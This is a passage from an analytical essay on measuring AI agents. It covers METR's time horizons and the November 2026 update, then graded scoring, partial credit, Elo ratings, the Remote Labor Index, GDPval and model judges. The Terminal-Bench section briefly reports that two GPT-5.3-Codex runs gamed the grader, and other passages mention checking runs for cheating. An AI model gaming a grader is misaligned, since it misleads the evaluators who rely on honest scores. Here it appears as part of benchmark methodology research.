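| Other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Private tasks only | down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5% to 10% either way | METR |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10% to 15% for recent models | METR |
| Correction for random errors in human times | down about 30% for the leading models, very uncertain | METR |
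| Failed human attempts included | up 28% to 47% | ErnestScribbler |

METR replies that reasonable alternative choices mostly keep the results within its published intervals. That is true, but it is a modest defense because the intervals are so wide. Most of METR's alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, so its estimates for the leading models in early 2026 were probably somewhat high, unless the effect of failed human attempts offset this.

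The rate of growth is more robust than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, but a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every human time is too high by a factor of two, models with recorded horizons of 4 and 16 hours really have horizons of 2 and 8, but the second model is still two doublings ahead of the first. The doubling time changes only if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, whose speed would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

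The check also used the same tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about 21%, so the trend seems more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to the human completion times.

### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November with a new task suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, and tasks that are more open-ended.

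The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates. If they are as rough as METR's earlier estimates, a task rated at 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Errors on single tasks largely average out over a suite, but consistently overestimating very long projects would raise every leading model's horizon.

On the new suite, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from a report by The Information. At the 3.6-month rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

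It is less clear that progress has sped up during 2026. METR's January suite already gave doubling times of 2.9 months (89 days) for models released since 2024 and 4.3 months for models released since 2023. The new figure lies between the two. Doubling times depend heavily on the first model included, so a comparison needs the same starting date and the same tasks.

The new result also can't be compared closely with the old ones. A working week, about 40 hours, is more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still within that model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The main advantage of the longer tasks is that they let METR report a figure above 16 hours.

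Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did less well than people.

METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". None of the designs was good enough to be useful in practice, so the bar must be lower than that. METR's researchers can judge what would help them in their own work, but other groups would find it hard to reproduce a score that depends on those researchers' opinions.

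Kinniment and colleagues warn in their full title that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure". Tasks with automatic graders have to keep getting longer to challenge the models, and the shorter tasks that still challenge them often have no automatic grader. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that it would remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more such work is needed.

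### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, which most jobs lack. Its original study rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning how many of the complicating features of real work they had. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that study passed more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been the main result.

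The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% is weak evidence about current agents. But the objection to using clean tasks still holds, and METR largely accepts it. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate an eight-hour working day, and that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, as they did in its merge study. It defends the growth trend more firmly than the horizon lengths themselves. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons were very different.

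In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time had little relation to success on tasks about understanding video, and a later study that found a weak relation across a broad range of office work. In such fields, a curve of success rate against human time still crosses 50% at some task length, but the model may fail many shorter tasks and pass many longer ones.

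AI developers have begun to report how their models do on internal work. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

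This is a good reason not to use METR's horizon to forecast what an agent will do in an office, but it is weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. Naam's comparison uses horizons that others inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 80% horizon is especially sensitive to the fitted slope. METR also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, which is much more than a factor of 33.

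Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, it would be a more serious problem for METR's defense, because the trend on clean tasks would no longer show how fast agents are improving at ordinary work. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this.

### Why tasks of days or weeks are hard to make

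Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At METR's rate of at least $50 an hour, the usual four or so attempts at a 160-hour task would cost about $32,000. Thirty such tasks would cost nearly $1 million, not including the cost of writing graders and running agents.

Much of that money would go to failed attempts, because METR also pays contractors who give up, run out of time or hand in work that the grader rejects. If half the attempts fail, each usable time costs twice as much. For 29% of the tasks in the January suite, METR couldn't get human times or judged the ones it had invalid, often because too few people had succeeded. The problem is worst among the long tasks, which is why 26 of the 31 long tasks had only estimated times.

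The agents' runs also take longer. METR's evaluation of a new model involves about 1,000 runs, which should take roughly a day in total, but METR often has to restart them because the software that runs the tasks breaks down or the tasks need repairs. The whole evaluation, including setting up the model and checking runs for cheating, typically takes at least one to two weeks. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would still need 40 hours for a 160-hour task, and a crash near the end could waste nearly all of that time. METR also has to set a generous token limit for such runs, so that agents don't fail tasks they could finish with more tokens.

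Even finding a single task that takes a month is hard. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A proper long task has parts that depend on one another, such as repairs to a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault.

Cotra argues that as tasks get longer, fewer of them are impossible to divide usefully among several people. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the result of the last one. But a team can plan a month-long software project, divide the work and build the parts at the same time. Most projects that take years may be collections of tasks that take weeks.

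If large projects can be divided into shorter tasks, an agent with a reliable horizon of 80 hours might manage projects of almost any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, and people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project. But agents can keep far more detailed records than people usually do, so the method could work for many software projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested rating very long tasks by how long a large team would need, which would give less weight to the sheer volume of work.

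An agent's measured horizon also depends on how well the tasks are specified. Cotra notes that by early 2026, when agents' measured horizon was about 12 hours, they had written a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a new system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs were unusually well specified. An agent writing a compiler, for example, can check thousands of times as it works whether the compiler translates programs correctly. A benchmark builder who looks for month-long tasks with reliable automatic graders will tend to find tasks like these, and the horizon measured on them could be much longer than the horizon for typical projects of the same length.

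Most work that lasts for weeks has no such test. Two good teams designing an evaluation or choosing a research direction would produce different results, and it might take months to learn which was better. METR's own researchers can score such work, but they need time to read it, and their verdict is rarely a plain pass or fail.

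## Scoring beyond pass or fail

In the Terminal-Bench task `query-optimize`, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query against a limit but reports only pass or fail. A query that barely meets the limit gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster. The November 2026 paper *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks to find out how much this discarded information matters. It concludes that much apparent saturation comes from the scoring, in which case harder tasks are not the only remedy.

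### Too coarse, and capped at the reference

A pass or fail result gives little information about a run, so it takes many tasks to separate two similar agents. The study sorted agents into tiers, which are groups that a benchmark can't tell apart statistically. In September 2024, the top ten agents on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. Each agent still had tasks left to solve, since the ten together solved 91% of the benchmark, more than any one of them did alone.

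Better tests would help only a little. The stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, while adjacent agents on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs whose scores differed. But rejecting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of adjacent agents was mostly noise. The correction did narrow the group of agents that might be best from 23 to five. Developers report scores of up to 95% for newer models, so these findings describe a somewhat older group of agents.

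Pass-or-fail scoring also gives no credit for beating the reference solution. ALE-Bench (unrelated to Agents' Last Exam) consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the best score on an optimization problem. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When the study instead passed any run that at least matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant, but they counted the same as runs that only matched it.

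Raising the pass mark did not solve this. With the contest winner as the standard, the newer leaders split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. A pass mark separates models only within one band of ability, and a higher mark moves that band up. The study did not simulate the new tasks that a real successor benchmark would also include.

As a remedy, it proposes a graded score that can exceed the reference. The table shows how many tiers the top models form under each kind of scoring (SWE-fficiency has only seven models).

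| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass or fail | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

Graded scoring clearly helped on ALE-Bench, helped slightly on AlgoTune, and made no difference or did harm where pass-or-fail scoring already separated the models. The evidence for the general claim about saturation therefore comes mostly from one benchmark. Graded scoring also needs a quantity to measure, whereas the tests for a bug fix only show whether it works. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a limit, and the study found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified and 30 from OSWorld-Verified.

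Where a task has a quantity to measure, though, the differences can be large. The study reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with graders that also printed the measurement, giving each of four models three tries. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate. On a task called `portfolio-optimization`, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Across all 13 tasks, the evidence for a ranking was much weaker. The printed values separated Opus 5 from Gemini only when failing runs were also counted. The values also helped catch cheating, because those from two GPT-5.3-Codex runs that had gamed the grader stood out.

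### The clipped log-ratio score

The proposed score compares an agent's result *J* with a baseline *J*₀, such as the running time of the original program, and a reference *J*₁, such as the running time of an expert's version:

score = log(*J* / *J*₀) / log(*J*₁ / *J*₀)

A result scores 0 if it is no better than the baseline or if it fails a separate correctness check. The score can't go above 3.

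Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and the expert's version takes 20.

| Agent's version | Score |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 2 |
| 0.5 seconds | 3 (3.7 without the limit) |
| 5 seconds, but wrong output | 0 |

With a logarithmic score, each halving of the time earns another half point, whatever the starting time. With a linear score based on speed, the 5-second version would earn 5 points and the half-second version 53, so one exceptional result could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the problems accounted for 79% of the linear score, but only 11% of the logarithmic score.

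The upper limit keeps weak references from inflating scores. Without it, an agent that made a program 10% faster would earn about 95 points if the expert had made it only 0.1% faster. But the limit also allows this score to saturate like any other. On ALE-Bench the limit affected only 4% of runs, and the study recommends replacing the reference on any task where the limit applies often.

An average of such scores can also mislead, because an agent that fails half its tasks and scores 2 on the rest has the same average as one that matches the expert on every task. The study therefore reports the pass rate first, then the graded score, and reports cost separately.

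### Tasks with no fixed top

AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to speed up numerical programs, has always used an open-ended, graded score. In the released runs of 18 models on 154 tasks, 70.6% of the agents' programs ran more than 1.1 times as fast as the reference solver. But the top ten models fall into only two tiers on the official score, so an open-ended score doesn't guarantee a clear ranking.

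The method of averaging can matter as much as the scale. SWE-fficiency averages speedups with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the smallest values. For speedups of 10 and 1, the ordinary average is 5.5 and the harmonic mean is 1.8. This official score places all seven models in a single tier, while plain pass-or-fail scoring on nearly the same tasks separates them into four.

Speed also leaves out much of what makes a program useful. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, gives each run a final score but requires it to meet a threshold on every metric and workload. Most runs that beat the human reference's final score missed at least one threshold. A program may be very fast on most inputs and unacceptably slow on one. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up whole applications, counts wrong output, out-of-memory errors and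 timeouts as failures. Neither check shows whether anyone could maintain the faster code.

Competition is another way to avoid a fixed maximum score. In CodeClash, models write and revise programs that compete with each other over several rounds, so the opposition gets stronger as models improve. A competition can still have a ceiling if its designers add one. According to *AgentTime* (2026), the score on Cowthello, one of METR's public tasks, is a program's lowest win rate against three fixed opponents, divided by 0.7 and capped at 1. A program that wins 95% of its games against every opponent therefore gets the same score as one that wins 70%.

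Evaluators usually turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into ratings with the Elo system, which began in chess. A lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Elo ratings have no maximum, but they measure a program only relative to others in the group. If every program became twice as good, the ratings could stay the same. Evaluators can keep the scale fixed by leaving some old programs or human entries in the group. A single rating also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

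### Credit for part of a task

Long tasks raise the opposite problem, because many agents fail all of them and score zero. Graders can record how far each agent got by scoring checkpoints or the items of a marking scheme. PaperBench, which has agents replicate research papers, uses a weighted tree of pass-or-fail checks and sets no overall pass mark. ClawMark also adds up weighted items. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that with this kind of scoring, even the best score from four tries reflects differences in partial success.

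Partial credit helps mainly to tell weaker agents apart. On ALE-Bench, pass-or-fail scoring put the older top ten models in one tier, while partial credit up to the level of the median human split them into two. The newer top ten remained tied because they had already reached the median human's level, where the credit stopped.

Checkpoint weights are hard to justify. Suppose a data analysis has five checkpoints: download the data, clean it, choose the right statistical method, make the charts and write the report. Agent A does everything except choose the right method. Agent B chooses the right method and completes two of the other steps. With equal weights, A leads 80% to 60%. If the method counts four times as much as each other step, B leads 75% to 50%. The second weighting seems to me to reflect the difficulty more fairly, but another evaluator could defend a different one.

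Partial credit can also reward work that is worthless until it is finished. An agent that moves a company's customer records to a new system might pass nine of ten checkpoints but leave both systems unusable. It would score 90%, although the company would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. On OSWorld 2.0, partial scores are far higher than completion rates.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded agents on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% on average. A month later, Hong tested stronger models, and none met the standard for an employee. The 65% average does not mean that agents could do anywhere near two-thirds of the jobs.

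A marking scheme and a direct comparison can also rank the same agents differently. Anthropic gives both for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work:

| Model | Marking scheme | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are less than a point apart on the marking scheme, but a gap of 189 Elo points implies that Opus 5.5 would win about three in four head-to-head comparisons. The results of those comparisons evidently depend on something the marking scheme doesn't measure, which could be sound overall judgment or just a more attractive layout.

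### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried a separate marking scheme for each project but abandoned this approach because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They have people judge the whole result instead.

The index contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. Each has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's result. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one, the client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. All but ten of the projects are private.

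Three evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six. The worst of the six agents succeeded on two projects. Those counts are too small to rank the agents, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents with each other. The resulting Elo ratings ranged from 411 to 509, with human professionals fixed at 1,000. The ratings showed steady improvement even though the agents almost never produced acceptable work.

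The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The standard error of a 41.3% rate on 240 projects is about 3.2 points, so Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is too large to be due to chance.

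Part of the earlier rise may come from better test conditions. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. No published comparison separates the effect of these changes from the effect of better models.

In METR's results, agents do worse on tasks that take people longer, but the Remote Labor Index does not show this pattern, so a time horizon would describe performance on its projects poorly. The agents tested in July still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

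### How far the judges agree

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether work was acceptable. Nearly all the work was unacceptable, so evaluators could have agreed almost as often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. If each accepted 5%, 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.4. Agreement should be easier to interpret now that agents succeed more often, though Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work becomes more complex.

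An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. That was probably long enough in 2025, when 18% of the results included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, but it may be too short to find a subtle error in a project that took a professional 29 hours. The evaluators also know which result is the professional's, and this could bias them in either direction.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used a blind comparison. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation saw the request and its files, then ranked unlabeled results. The blinding was imperfect because models had recognizable habits, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

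In October 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, but a single win rate doesn't separate the two qualities. Far stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A win rate counts all losses equally, but their severity varied. When other experts reviewed comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of them. They rated most of the rest acceptable but weaker, and about 3% of all the losses catastrophic, for example because the work was dangerously wrong.

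Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what a win rate is worth to a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task if the model's work is worse:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 won outright 39% of the time. It took about 4.5 minutes per task, a review took 109 minutes and the human expert took 404. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the task whenever GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way saved only about a tenth of the time. This estimate may understate the savings because it assumes that every losing result is useless. It also leaves out the effects of catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the savings.

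Both benchmarks also use well-defined tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole occupations. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves dealing with a client or team. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

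### The cost of people and the errors of model judges

Evaluating each of 240 projects three times, at 11.4 minutes per evaluation, takes about 137 hours per agent. GDPval is far more expensive to grade. Each model produced three results per task, and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, worth at least $90,000 at the wages Patwardhan and colleagues assume.

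*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that such judgment will become steadily scarcer and that private companies will pay for too little of it, because they capture only part of the benefit of a sound benchmark. Such underfunding is plausible for any public good. The prediction of growing scarcity is less certain, because the paper's model assumes that costs rise ever more steeply with difficulty.

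Model judges are the obvious substitute for human graders. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors cancel out or all favor the same side. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

The Center for AI Safety tested this with a judge that opens the files in real applications. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, about the same share that people had accepted. It then used the judge to score the work of two new models.

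| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models much as the human results did (rank correlation 0.90), but it overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the problem, and today's agents are weak at operating 3D software.

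This is a serious problem for tracking progress, because a judge calibrated on old models may be least accurate on the new ones that evaluators most want to measure. Better judges may narrow the gap, but evaluators can find out only by having people grade new results. Model judges are more dependable on narrow questions, as they were on the checkpoints of OSWorld 2.0. An evaluator could use model judges for such questions and have people grade a random sample of whole results from every new model.

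### Choosing a score

| Score | Most useful for | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Work that is either right or useless | It ignores everything above and below the pass mark |
| Graded score with room above the reference | Speed, cost and other measurable quantities | Most tasks have no single quantity that captures good work |
| Checkpoints | Comparing agents that rarely finish, and finding where they fail | The weights are arbitrary, and unfinished work may have no value |
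| Head-to-head rating | Ranking agents at any level | It doesn't show whether any of the work is good enough |
| Human judgment of the whole | Deciding whether a client would accept the work | It is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree |

Pass-or-fail scoring still has some uses after the best agents score near 100%. On the repaired tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the strongest systems fail fewer than 1%, but smaller and cheaper ones pass between 87.2% and 97.5%, and between 52.9% and 88.2% on the hard subset. Most agents in use are not the very best, so those differences matter to people choosing among them. A developer can also run the tasks after each change to a product. If every recent system solves a task and the new version fails it, the change has probably broken something.
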